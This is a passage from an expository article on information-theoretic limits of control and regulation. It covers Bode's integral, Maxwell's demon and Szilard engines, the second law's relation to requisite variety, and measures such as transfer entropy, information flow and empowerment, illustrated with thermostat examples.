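where y(t) is the reading at time t. Ordinary mutual information between the full histories of x and y would also count the dependence that the controller creates by acting on x. Li and colleagues prove that the directed information rate about the growing directions must be at least the rate in the data-rate theorem, whatever kind of sensor is used. Random disturbances to the system do not lower this requirement.

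For a linear sensor with Gaussian noise, the rate can be calculated exactly. If the deviation doubles at each step (a = 2) and the disturbances and the sensor noise have equal variances, the sensor provides 1.19 bits per step. One bit offsets the doubling, and the other 0.19 bits offset the new disturbances. A noisier sensor of this type would still provide more than one bit per step, because the deviation would grow until it stood out from the noise.

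A sensor with a limited range may not provide enough information. Suppose its signal stays between −1 and 1, however large x becomes, and Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 is added to it. The signal's variance is at most 1, so the formula of Li and colleagues limits the information to ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits per step. No controller can then keep the mean-square deviation bounded when a = 2. The noise variance would have to be at most 1/3 for control to be possible.

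Exceeding the minimum rate does not guarantee success, because low entropy does not always mean small errors. A sensor might measure how far a broom leans but not in which direction. Someone who only watches the readings can then know the size of the angle precisely but not whether the broom leans left or right, and the mean-square error grows as the broom falls. Li and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore includes a term for how far the remaining uncertainty departs from a single bell curve. A controller may still succeed without meeting this condition. With this sensor, for example, it could push the broom and work out the direction from whether the angle increased.

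### Bode's integral

Even with perfect sensors and channels, feedback has a cost, which the engineer Hendrik Bode described in 1945. The sensitivity |S(ω)| is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. At 0.1, feedback removes nine tenths of the disturbance, and at 2 it doubles it. For a linear system with a delay of at least one step, Bode's formula is

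(1/2π) ∫ log₂|S(ω)| dω = Σ log₂|λ|

where the integral runs from −π to π and the sum includes only the growing directions. For a stable system the sum is zero, so a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. If it halves them over half of the frequency range, it must on average double them over the other half.

For example, the controller that cancels 0.9 times yesterday's disturbance reduces very slow changes to a tenth of their size but multiplies changes that alternate from day to day by 1.9. It helps overall when the disturbance consists mainly of slow changes, as in the earlier example. If each day's disturbance were independent of the last, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the same controller would raise the temperature's standard deviation to 1.35 °C.

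Entropy shows why the exchange is unavoidable. For a linear system with a Gaussian disturbance, the average of log₂|S(ω)| is the entropy rate of the error minus that of the disturbance. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* that no causal controller, even a nonlinear or time-varying one, can make this difference negative without advance information about the disturbance. Feedback can remove the predictable part of a disturbance, which lowers the entropy of the error at any one moment, but it cannot reduce the new uncertainty that arrives at each step.

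An unstable system increases the difference by at least the sum of log₂|λ| in the data-rate theorem. Fang and Zhu's 2020 bound on the root-mean-square error is also multiplied by the product of the growth factors, so it doubles when a = 2. The "error" in these results is the combined push of the disturbance and the controller on the system, which can differ from the deviation x. When a = 2 and the disturbance is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a correction of −1.5x gives the push a standard deviation of 2, the minimum the bound allows, and leaves x with a standard deviation of 1.15. A correction of −2x reduces the standard deviation of x to 1 but raises that of the push to 2.24.

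The capacity of the feedback channel limits how much a controller can gain from Bode's trade-off. In Gupta and Murray's formula, stabilizing the system uses part of the capacity, and only the rest can reduce disturbances. If a = 2 and the channel carries 3 bits per step, stabilizing takes 1 bit, so the reductions in log₂|S(ω)|, averaged over all frequencies, can be at most 2 bits.

Advance information is the only way to reduce the entropy rate itself. Martins and colleagues consider a disturbance that takes time to reach the system, while a remote sensor sends a warning ahead through a channel of capacity C. They mention sight and hearing as natural examples, and the cow's skin plays a similar role when it senses cold air before the blood cools. The limit then becomes

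entropy rate of error − entropy rate of disturbance ≥ Σ log₂|λ| − C

Each bit of warning per step can therefore lower the error's entropy rate by at most one bit. Martins and colleagues construct a system with a Gaussian channel that reaches this limit. Conant and Ashby were right that sensing causes lets a regulator do things it could not do by sensing only errors. But perfectly cancelling a disturbance that varies continuously and unpredictably would require a warning channel with unlimited capacity.

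## Do these limits follow from the second law of thermodynamics?

The entropy in the theorems on regulation has the same formula, apart from units, as the entropy that physicists use to study heat. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. A regulator that lowers the entropy of its surroundings might therefore seem to break this law, and the limits on regulators might seem to follow from it. Physicists have studied both possibilities using an imaginary regulator called Maxwell's demon.

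### Maxwell's demon

James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that operates a door between two containers of gas. If it lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, one container heats up and the other cools. An engine could then run on the temperature difference, contrary to the second law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* describes a simpler "pressure demon", which lets molecules through in one direction only and so collects them all on one side. For this demon, D is the initial state of the molecules, R is the pattern in which the door opens and closes, and E is where the molecules end up.

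*Do-Divergence*, a post on the theory of agents, works out how much information the pressure demon needs without assuming the second law. It compares the demon with a blind one that opens and closes the door in the same patterns, with the same frequencies, but independently of the molecules. As with a regulator and its blurred copy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their outcomes is at most I(D;R). The blind demon leaves each molecule equally likely to be on either side, while a perfect demon puts every molecule on the right, so the divergence is one bit per molecule. A perfect demon therefore needs at least n bits to sort n molecules, or about 2.5 × 10²² bits for a litre of air.

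The inequality is purely mathematical, but the claim about the blind demon depends on physics. If the door were a one-way valve, all the molecules would collect on the right without anyone needing information. Such a valve does not work for single molecules, because if it is light enough for one molecule to push open, its own thermal motion also opens it at random and lets molecules back.

### Conservation of entropy

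Touchette and Lloyd first argued for their bound on control from a physical principle. In a closed system, the laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the entropy of the whole stays constant. Let Y be the controller together with everything else that interacts with the system, and let Y′ be its state afterwards. Then H(D,Y) = H(E,Y′). Writing each joint entropy as the sum of two entropies minus their mutual information gives

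H(D) − H(E) = [H(Y′) − H(Y)] + I(D;Y) − I(E;Y′)

The system can therefore lose entropy either because the entropy of everything else rises or because the controller uses information it already has about the system. Under blind control I(D;Y) is zero, so the entropy of everything else must rise by at least as much as the system's entropy falls.

Touchette and Lloyd then add the information term to the most that blind control can achieve. This step has a gap, because the other two terms can be larger under sighted control, as they are in the box with the piston. Their 2004 proof, which uses conditional entropies, avoids this gap and does not require a closed system.

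The conservation relation comes from *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy* (Lloyd, 1989), which also gives a limit on what a demon with finite memory can do. Without raising entropy anywhere else, the demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings by at most the memory's maximum entropy minus the memory's initial entropy. A blank one-terabyte memory allows a reduction of 8 × 10¹² bits, enough to sort about one in three billion of the molecules in a litre of air. Lloyd concludes that a demon with human-scale recording devices has a negligible effect on a gas, but leaves open the possibility that systems already highly correlated with their environment could do much more.

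### The energy value of a bit

In 1929 Leo Szilard simplified the Maxwell's demon thought experiment to an engine with a single molecule in a box kept in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The engine works in four steps.

1. A partition divides the box into two equal halves.
2. The demon finds out which half contains the molecule, which takes one bit of information.
3. If the molecule is in the right half, the demon moves that half to the left.
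4. The molecule pushes the partition outwards until it has the whole box again. It does work as it pushes and takes in the same amount of energy as heat from the surroundings.

The work per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A terabyte of information, used perfectly, would yield only enough energy to lift a one-milligram grain of sand about two millimetres.

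Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, proved that no feedback controller can do better per bit. Let W be the work that the controller extracts and ΔF the change in the system's free energy, which is the energy available for work at a fixed temperature. Then

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I(D;R)

with the information in nats. Without feedback the last term is zero, and this is the ordinary second law.

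The core of the proof is the Touchette-Lloyd bound with a baseline of zero. Sagawa and Ueda treat the system and its heat bath as one large system. Any fixed operation on it is reversible and leaves its entropy unchanged, so feedback can lower that entropy by at most I(D;R). Multiplying by kT then converts the entropy from nats to energy. The limit is exact only if the state after the feedback no longer depends on the measurement result and the system ends in thermal equilibrium. Sagawa and Ueda prove this for quantum systems, using a quantum form of mutual information that reduces to the ordinary one for classical measurements. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives similar limits without requiring the feedback step to be reversible.

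The demon does not break the second law, because its memory fills up and it has to erase the old record before starting a new cycle. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work, exactly the amount Szilard's engine gains. *Do-Divergence* objects that Landauer derived this minimum by assuming the second law, so it cannot explain why the law holds. The conservation relation partly answers the objection. Erasure turns two memory states into one, so in a closed system the bit of entropy lost from the memory has to go elsewhere, whether or not one assumes the second law.

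### Two laboratory tests

*Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) describes the first working version of Szilard's demon. The team fixed a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass plate at a single point, so the pair could rotate. An electric field gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase. Thermal motion sometimes carried it up a step, but more often down.

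Every 44 milliseconds, a camera and computer measured the pair's angle. If the angle was in a chosen region, which happened 5.9% of the time, the computer shifted the staircase so that the pair would probably settle on the next step up. Otherwise the computer did nothing. Each measurement gave 0.22 nats of information, or 0.32 bits, so the theoretical limit was a gain of 0.22 kT per cycle. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measurement and shift, the pair's free energy rose by 0.062 kT more than the work done on it, which is 28% of the limit.

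With longer delays, the pair went down the staircase instead. The measurement was as informative as before about where the pair had been, but less so about where it was when the staircase shifted. Toyabe and colleagues also tested an equation that involves the whole spread of gains and losses, not only their average, and it held over a broad range of delays. The computer and camera used energy too, so the experiment as a whole obeyed the ordinary second law.

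Barker, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics in a Quantum Dot Szilard Engine*, used a quantum dot, a tiny region of a semiconductor wire that held either one or two electrons with equal probability. A second dot nearby detected how many, with an error rate of about 2%. The controller raised or lowered the first dot's energy level depending on the reading, then slowly returned it to its starting value. They could also add errors deliberately, and the extracted work stayed below the mutual-information limit throughout.

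They compared this limit with one based on what they call inferable entropy. To measure it, they ran the process backwards and counted how often a final reading matched the operation they had applied. The table gives calculated values for an ideal, very slow version of the engine that moves the energy level by 0.75 kT, one of the settings they used. All energies are in units of kT.

| Sensor errors | Work extracted | Limit from mutual information | Limit from inferable entropy |
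|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.291 | 0.595 | 0.296 |
| 30% | 0.081 | 0.082 | 0.134 |

The mutual-information limit is far too loose when the sensor is accurate, because the controller has more information than it can use with such a small shift of the energy level. The limit is almost exact when the sensor is poor, because the shift then suits the amount of information. Barker and colleagues also found that either limit can be the tighter one.

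Other groups have come closer to Szilard's ideal. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes an engine based on a single-electron box that extracted kT ln 2 per bit with a fidelity of 75%. According to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025), researchers have since moved from demonstrating the principle to increasing the engines' power and efficiency.

### Is requisite variety a case of the second law?

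Ashby and Dewhurst agreed that the law of requisite variety is not an empirical discovery. If it followed from the second law, however, it would rest on a fact about nature. Zwick (1978), in *Requisite Variety and the Second Law*, argues that it does follow, provided one views regulation as a process in time. The regulator lowers the system's entropy by raising its own, and their combined entropy cannot fall.

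The controlled bit from the Touchette-Lloyd theorem illustrates this. A fair bit and a blank memory together have one bit of entropy. The controller copies the bit into the memory, then flips the bit if the memory contains a 1. The bit is now certainly 0, but the memory is equally likely to contain 0 or 1. The total entropy is still one bit, but it has moved from the system into the controller's memory.

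Zwick contrasts this with Erwin Schrödinger's account, in which living things stay ordered by taking in order from their surroundings or discarding disorder into them. An animal does this when it eats and gives off heat. Ashby's regulator instead shifts the disorder into a part of the organism itself.

For a closed system made up only of D and R, the derivation is short. Suppose that R keeps its record while it acts. Because the laws of motion never merge two states of the whole, different starting states with the same record must lead to different outcomes. In Ashby's table, this means that no outcome appears twice in a column, which is the condition he had to assume. Conservation of entropy then gives

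H(E) + H(R) ≥ H(E,R) = H(D,R) ≥ H(D)

and so H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), which is Ashby's law.

But the law holds whenever the columns meet the condition, whatever the reason. It applies to a board game or a butler's choice of drinks, where temperature and heat play no part. Touchette and Lloyd likewise say that their own theorem does not rely on thermodynamic principles or "even physical principles for that matter". They need physics only to convert bits into heat.

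The second law also does not imply the simple form of Ashby's law in general. The marble in a bowl violates the simple form, but it obeys the second law because friction warms the bowl and the air. The two laws coincide only if the disorder can go only into the regulator, which requires a closed system with reversible dynamics. When the surroundings can absorb some of the disorder, Ashby's law needs the buffering term K.

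Everyday regulators also use far more energy than the second law requires, so it rarely limits them. Removing two bits of uncertainty about a room's temperature takes at least about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a one-kilowatt heater uses more than 10²³ times as much every second. If the heater fails to control the temperature because it has too few settings, the number of settings, rather than thermodynamics, explains the failure.

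### Memory and patterned inputs

Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, look for a thermodynamic version of requisite variety in devices they call information ratchets. A ratchet moves along a tape of symbols, interacts once with each and may change it. It turns heat into work while making the tape more disordered. If h and h′ are the entropy rates of the tape before and after, in bits per symbol, then the average work per symbol satisfies

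W ≤ kT ln 2 × (h′ − h)

This bound differs from Sagawa and Ueda's because it depends on patterns within the tape rather than on information that the controller shares with the system.

Suppose the tape reads 01010101... Half the symbols are 0s and half are 1s, but each one is completely predictable from the one before, so h is zero and the bound allows up to kT ln 2 of work per symbol. A ratchet without memory cannot extract any of this work, because its average output depends only on how often each symbol occurs, and those frequencies are the same as for fair coin tosses. To exploit the pattern, a ratchet needs at least two internal states to keep track of which symbol comes next. In a companion paper, Boyd and colleagues construct a ratchet with memory that extracts work from this tape.

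If the symbols are independent of one another, memory doesn't help. Boyd and colleagues prove that for binary tapes of this kind, no ratchet with finite memory extracts more work than the best one without memory. The best case is a tape of all 1s. A ratchet that changes each 1 to a 0 with probability p gains kT ln(1/p) per change, so its average gain per symbol is

kT × p ln(1/p)

Each change yields more work when changes are rarer, and the work per symbol is greatest at p = 1/e, or about 37%. The ratchet then gains 0.37 kT per symbol, well below the 0.69 kT that the entropy bound allows for a tape of all 1s. A whole class of devices can therefore be unable to reach a limit derived from entropy.

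Boyd and colleagues sum up their results as "memory leverages memory" and present them as a parallel to Ashby's law. The parallel is loose, since a ratchet doesn't hold anything steady and its output is more disordered than its input. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that a ratchet without memory might be best for some other patterned tape. But they do establish that a device that responds only to the present symbol cannot exploit a pattern in time. This result resembles the internal model principle for controllers.

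A ratchet with unlimited memory can exceed the bound. Boyd and colleagues describe one with infinitely many states that gains 0.74 kT per symbol from a tape of all 1s. Its internal state becomes more uncertain at every step, so entropy builds up in the ratchet as well as on the tape. The bound holds once the calculation includes the ratchet's entropy, just as the second law holds for Maxwell's demon once the calculation includes the entropy of its memory.

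## Does shared information show that a component controls its surroundings?

A regulator that does better than any blind one must share information with its environment. But a component can also share a great deal of information with its surroundings without controlling them, so shared information alone does not show control. An excellent regulator may even share no information with the quantity it controls.

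### Information without control

In the guessing game with five-digit binary strings, a player who sees all five digits can copy them and lower the output's entropy to zero. If the player instead flips every digit, entering 10011 when the string is 01100, the entry still identifies the computer's string, so I(D;R) is 5 bits. But the entry never matches, so the computer always outputs its own string, which has 5 bits of entropy. A player who sees none of the digits can lower the entropy slightly, because some guesses will match.

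The swapped entry also predicts the output perfectly, because the swap can be reversed. H(E|R) is therefore zero, while H(E) is 5 bits. Similarly, the broken heater's display predicted the indoor temperature without controlling it.

Two variables can also share information because both depend on a third. Suppose a house has no heating, so it is as cold indoors as outdoors, and the neighbour's heater is on at 0 and 5 °C and off at 10 and 15 °C. The neighbour's heater shares one bit of information with the indoor temperature of the unheated house, but neither affects the other. Among days with the same outside temperature, the two share no information, so I(E;R|D) = 0.

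Allen and colleagues recommend a similar check in genetics. If one gene boosts a second, which boosts a third, the first and third can share a lot of information without any direct link. Comparing cases in which the second gene is equally active can reveal that the link is indirect. Such checks work only if the investigator has measured the common cause or the intermediate step.

### Independence as a sign of success

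The player who copies the computer's string enters a different string each time, but the output is always 00000. This player's entry therefore shares no information with the output, while the digit-swapping player's entry shares 5 bits with it.

Touchette and Lloyd prove a general result of this kind under one condition. Every action must remove the same number of bits, b, whether it acts on the full range of starting states or on the narrower range that remains after a reading. Then H(E|R) = H(D|R) − b. Since H(E) = H(E|R) + I(E;R), it follows that

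H(D) − H(E) = b + I(D;R) − I(E;R)

A blind controller can remove at most b bits of entropy from the same starting distribution. The benefit of sensing is therefore the information the controller gathers minus the information its state still shares with the outcome. The controller is optimal, meaning that each bit it gathers removes one more bit of entropy, exactly when I(E;R) = 0.

Four heaters illustrate the formula. The outside temperature is 0, 5, 10 or 15 °C with equal probability, and each heater has settings that should add 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees. The first heater works properly, the second is wired backwards, the third changes its setting correctly but produces no heat, and the fourth changes its setting at random.

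| Heater | Indoors when it is 0, 5, 10 and 15 °C outside | I(D;R), bits | I(E;R), bits | H(E), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Backwards | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No heat | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| By lot | anything from 5 to 35 | 0 | 0.656 | 2.656 |

Adding a fixed number of degrees does not change the entropy, so b is zero. In each row, the entropy removed from the weather's 2 bits is I(D;R) − I(E;R). For the heater that picks at random, this is −0.656 bits, because its choices make the room less predictable than the weather.

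Independence does not prove control without the condition on the actions. Suppose the computer in the guessing game ignores the player and outputs a new random string each time. The output is independent of the player's entry, but the player has no control over it. The condition fails because the computer removes no entropy from the full range of strings, but adds 5 bits when the player already knows the string.

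Allen and colleagues describe a regulator's job as minimising the mutual information between the environment and the component it protects. The working heater does this, since nobody could tell the weather from the indoor temperature. But the heater that picks at random also lowers the mutual information, from 2 bits in an unheated house to 0.656, while making the room less steady. A low value can even mean that regulation has failed, as in a greenhouse that should be warmer by day than at night.

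### Milton Friedman's thermostat

Suppose someone records the outside temperature, the fuel burned and the indoor temperature in the house with the working heater. Fuel use rises when it gets colder outside, but the indoor temperature is unrelated to either. A careless observer might conclude that heating has no effect indoors and that burning fuel cools the weather. Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat.

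This question arises in economics because a central bank tries to hold inflation steady, much as a thermostat holds a temperature. In Taylor's *An Interview with Milton Friedman*, Friedman suggests that the US central bank had in effect installed "a new and improved thermostatic controller" in the 1990s. A blog post, *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017), quotes economists who found that measured expectations of inflation did not help forecast changes in inflation. They thought this was probably a side effect of the central bank's success in keeping expectations stable. They may be right, but the data could look the same if expectations had no effect on inflation.

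The correlations can vanish even when control is imperfect. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that sensed only the variable it was regulating and kept adjusting its output until the error disappeared. The disturbance varied slowly, and the controller reduced its effect by a factor of about 23.

| Pair of variables | Direct influence? | Correlation |
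|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controller's output | no | −0.999 |
| Controller's output and regulated variable | yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and regulated variable | yes | 0.043 |

Kennaway treats the last two figures as indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is between two variables that affect each other only through a third, and neither is correlated with that third variable. Longer runs and different controller settings do not change this pattern. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that a cause and its effect are correlated unless several influences happen to cancel. A good controller systematically breaks this assumption because its purpose is to cancel influences.

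Small errors in control can help an observer who has measured the disturbance to detect the controller's effect. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a householder who checks the outside temperature every morning and sets the heating to cancel it, with small random mistakes. Suppose the outside temperature has a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the mistakes and draughts each add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The heating then shares only 0.004 bits of information with the indoor temperature. Once the outside temperature is known, they share 0.5 bits, because the mistakes vary the heating even on days with the same weather, which makes its effect visible. A regression of indoor temperature on weather and heating correctly finds that the two have equal and opposite effects.

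This remedy depends on measuring nearly everything the controller responds to. In Kennaway's simulation, the regulated variable is the sum of the disturbance and the controller's output, so its correlation with that sum is exactly 1. When a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation with the measured sum fell to 0.132, because the unmeasured part was much larger than the error the controller left.

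An experiment can reveal control that passive observation misses. In the psychologist William Powers's test for the controlled variable, an investigator applies a disturbance that should change a variable and checks whether the variable changes. If it barely moves, a regulator may be holding it steady, and anything that changes in the opposite direction to the disturbance may be the regulator's action. The disturbance has to be weak and slow enough for the regulator to counteract. The investigator must also rule out passive buffering, because a variable can stay steady without a regulator, as the position of a nailed-down object does.

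Experiments on regulated systems can still mislead. Kennaway gives the example of a candle placed near a room thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, so the furnace burns less and the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat detects only its own temperature and cannot distinguish a candle from a crowd of people or a warm day, but an investigator who sees these effects might search for a candle detector.

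### Transfer entropy

Researchers have proposed several measures that go beyond mutual information. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy because mutual information has no direction and cannot separate information that two systems exchange from information they share through a common history or a common input. In the simplest form, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives, the transfer entropy from R to E is

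T(R→E) = H(E(t+1) | E(t)) − H(E(t+1) | E(t), R(t))

Transfer entropy from R to E measures how much the present state of R improves a prediction of the next E when the present E is already known. Suppose a coin toss sets a switch every minute, and a lamp turns on or off to match the switch's position a minute later. The transfer entropy is one bit from switch to lamp and zero from lamp to switch, although their states at any one moment are independent.

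Transfer entropy uses only observed frequencies, so it measures prediction, which can differ from influence. Suppose each day's weather is independent of the last, and each heater chooses its setting in the morning, before the indoor temperature responds. T(R→E) is then the same as I(E;R) in the table of four heaters. It is zero for the working heater and 2 bits for the one that produces no heat, whose setting predicts the afternoon's temperature because both depend on the weather. Conditioning on the room's own past does not remove this common cause. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) therefore treats transfer entropy and causal effect as separate quantities, and says that measuring an effect requires some kind of intervention.

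James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) argue in *Information Flows?* that transfer entropy can also overestimate flow and underestimate influence. It underestimates influence when, for example, a timer turns a lamp on and off in strict alternation. The lamp's past already predicts its future, so the transfer entropy from the timer is zero even though the timer controls the lamp completely.

The other lamp has a button that reverses its state, and a coin toss decides whether someone presses it. The transfer entropy from button to lamp is one bit. But knowing only whether the button is pressed, or only the lamp's present state, doesn't help predict whether the lamp will be on. The two together determine it, so it is misleading to say that the bit flowed from the button. This objection is to the word "flow", since the button does affect the lamp.

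Transfer entropy is therefore better suited to measuring the information a component has about its surroundings than its effect on them. Transfer entropy from environment to regulator measures how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the regulator's next state. This is one way to estimate the new information that reaches the regulator.

### Information flow under intervention

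To measure what a component does, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani replaced observation with intervention in a measure they published in 2008. Let p(e|do(r)) be the probability of outcome e when someone sets R to r by hand, whatever would normally determine it. The information flow from R to E is

I(R→E) = Σ p(r) p(e|do(r)) log₂ [p(e|do(r)) / p*(e)]

where the sum runs over settings and outcomes, and p*(e) = Σ p(r′) p(e|do(r′)) is the overall probability of e under these interventions. As *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains, this is the mutual information that R and E would have if someone randomised R.

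Suppose an experimenter sets the working heater at random. At any one setting, the weather leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the indoor temperature. Across all settings, the uncertainty is 2.656 bits, so the information flow is the difference, 0.656 bits. The heater wired backwards gives the same figure, and the heater that produces no heat gives zero. Information flow therefore shows whether a heater affects the room, but not whether the effect is useful.

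The result depends on what else the experimenter fixes. Ay and Polani's conditional version holds other variables at chosen values and weights each setting of R by how often it would occur under those conditions. If the outside temperature is fixed at 0 °C, the working heater always adds 20 degrees, so no other setting enters the calculation and the conditional flow is zero. For the heater that picks its setting at random, the flow is 2 bits.

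*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises two further difficulties. An intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. The contributions of separate components also need not add up to their combined contribution. For example, the flow from the working heater alone is 0.656 bits, but the flow from the heater and the weather together is zero, because their states normally occur only in combinations that bring the room to 20 °C.

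*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) adds that information flow cannot isolate every kind of effect. Suppose people open a window when the radiators are hot. Information flow can measure the heater's effect with the window fixed in one position, but not its effect if the window stayed where it would otherwise have been.

*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) proposes a different measure, causal information gain, for judging which variable has the most control over an outcome. This measure is the outcome's entropy before anyone intervenes, minus its average entropy when someone sets the variable R. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) confirms that causal information gain differs from information flow in both concept and value.

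The gain can be negative for a working regulator. The working heater keeps H(E) at zero, but fixing its setting by hand lets the weather affect the house again and raises the entropy to 2 bits, so the gain is −2 bits. The gain is zero for the heater that produces no heat, so ranking components by gain would put the useless heater above the working one. The size of the negative gain still shows how much steadiness the house loses when someone overrides the thermostat.

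### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max I(R;S)

Here S is a later reading, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions from the present situation. A robot that can take one step in any of four directions or stay put has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of empowerment in an open space, if it can sense its position. In a corner, where walls block two directions, it has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Klyubin and colleagues proposed that an agent without a specific goal could seek situations where its empowerment is high.

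When it is 0 °C outside, the working heater can bring the room to 5, 10, 15 or 20 °C, so its empowerment is 2 bits, even though it always heats the room to 20 °C. Touchette and Lloyd use a similar quantity, I(E;R|D=d), to measure how much someone can control the final state by manipulating the controller. Empowerment differs in taking the largest possible value of the quantity and in using the agent's own reading in place of the outcome.

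That choice makes the measure depend on the sensor. If the indoor thermometer shows only whether the room is below 12 °C, the heater's empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the thermometer fails, empowerment drops to zero, even though the heater can warm the room as well as before.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on which outcomes are desirable, so the heater wired backwards has 2 bits as well. Empowerment can be hard to calculate for longer plans, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With four settings and ten steps, there are more than a million.

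### Semantic information

None of these measures shows which information a system needs. In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert defined semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs to maintain its own existence. To find it, they compare the system with a scrambled version. Scrambling preserves the frequency of each internal state and each environment state but breaks the connection between them. If the scrambled system is worse at maintaining itself, the connection was valuable.

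Suppose a squirrel remembers which of four trees holds its winter food, and also whether the door of a nearby hut is open or shut. It has 2 bits about the food and 1 bit about the door, and it can search only one tree before it starves. If someone scrambles all 3 bits, the squirrel picks the right tree a quarter of the time, so its chance of survival falls from 100% to 25%. If someone scrambles only the bit about the door, the chance stays at 100%. If the squirrel remembers only which pair of trees includes the right one, the chance is 50%. The semantic information is the smallest amount of information that preserves the original chance of survival. Here it is the 2 bits about the food.

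The example uses survival for simplicity, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert judge a system by whether it keeps its entropy low, since living things gradually lose their organisation after they die. They also apply the method to information that a system gathers over time, which they measure with transfer entropy.

The answer depends on the standard of success, the length of time and the boundary between system and environment. By the original standard, continued existence, a room thermostat may have no semantic information about the weather, because it would still exist if its readings were useless. An investigator can instead use room temperature as the standard, scrambling the thermostat's connection with the weather and counting the days when the room is at 20 °C. Scrambling lowers the share of such days from 100% to 25% for the working heater, but raises it from zero to 25% for the heater wired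 backwards, which means that the second heater's information was making its control of the temperature worse.

The table compares the measures for the four heaters, in bits. Empowerment is calculated for a day with known weather and an accurate indoor thermometer. The last row gives the minimum information about the weather needed to match each heater's share of days at 20 °C.

| Measure | Aspect of the component | Working | Backwards | No heat | By lot |
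|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy to the room | what it knows about the coming temperature | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.656 |
| Information flow to the room | what it does | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Empowerment | what it could do | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information needed for its success | what it needs to know | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The working heater has the highest figure only in the last row, and calculating that row requires deciding what temperature the room should be.

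## What has been measured in real regulators?

We could calculate the figures for the four heaters exactly because we knew every probability. Researchers studying a real regulator have to estimate the probabilities from limited observations, and small samples make almost any component appear to carry a lot of information. The most detailed measurements so far come from single cells. Many of these studies measure only how many bits a cell's response carries, but a few also compare that number with what the cell achieves.

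### Information from nothing

Suppose an investigator sorts the outside temperature, D, into ten ranges and a heater's output, R, into another ten, then records both on 100 days. If the heater runs at random, I(D;R) is zero. But the 100 observations fall unevenly among the 100 possible combinations, and the calculation treats every chance cluster as a real connection. On average, the estimate of I(D;R) is too high by about

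(states of R − 1)(states of D − 1) / (2N ln 2)

where N is the number of observations. Here that is 81/138.6, or 0.58 bits.

This figure is the difference between two errors. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) gives Panzeri and Treves's formulas for them. The estimate of H(D) is too low by 0.06 bits because chance makes some temperatures look more common than others. The estimate of H(D|R) is too low by 0.65 bits because there are only about ten observations for each heater output. In the extreme case where every value of R occurs only once, the estimate of H(D|R) is zero and the regulator appears to determine D perfectly.

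The formula assumes plenty of data, so *A unified approach to the study of temporal, correlational and rate coding* recommends many more trials of each stimulus than there are classes of response. When both variables are evenly distributed and independent, a direct calculation for 100 observations gives an average excess of 0.69 bits, so subtracting 0.58 bits leaves about 0.1 bits of false information. With 10,000 observations, the average excess falls to 0.006 bits. Neighbouring readings in a time series resemble each other, however, so 10,000 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

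Shuffling the data is a way to check for bias without a formula. The investigator pairs each day's temperature with the heater output from another day, chosen at random, and repeats the calculation. Shuffling destroys any real connection, so any remaining information is bias, which the investigator can subtract from the original estimate. *Information and Protein Interfaces* tried this on up to 156,566 contacts between atoms of neighbouring proteins. As the sample grew, the shuffled information fell towards zero, while the corrected estimate soon stabilised. With very small samples, even the corrected estimate was too high.

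Another method relies on the bias being roughly proportional to 1/N. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024) calculates the information from a whole recording of neurons, then from 90% of it, and so on down to 10%. It plots these results against 1/N and extends a straight line through them to 1/N = 0 to estimate what an infinitely long recording would give.

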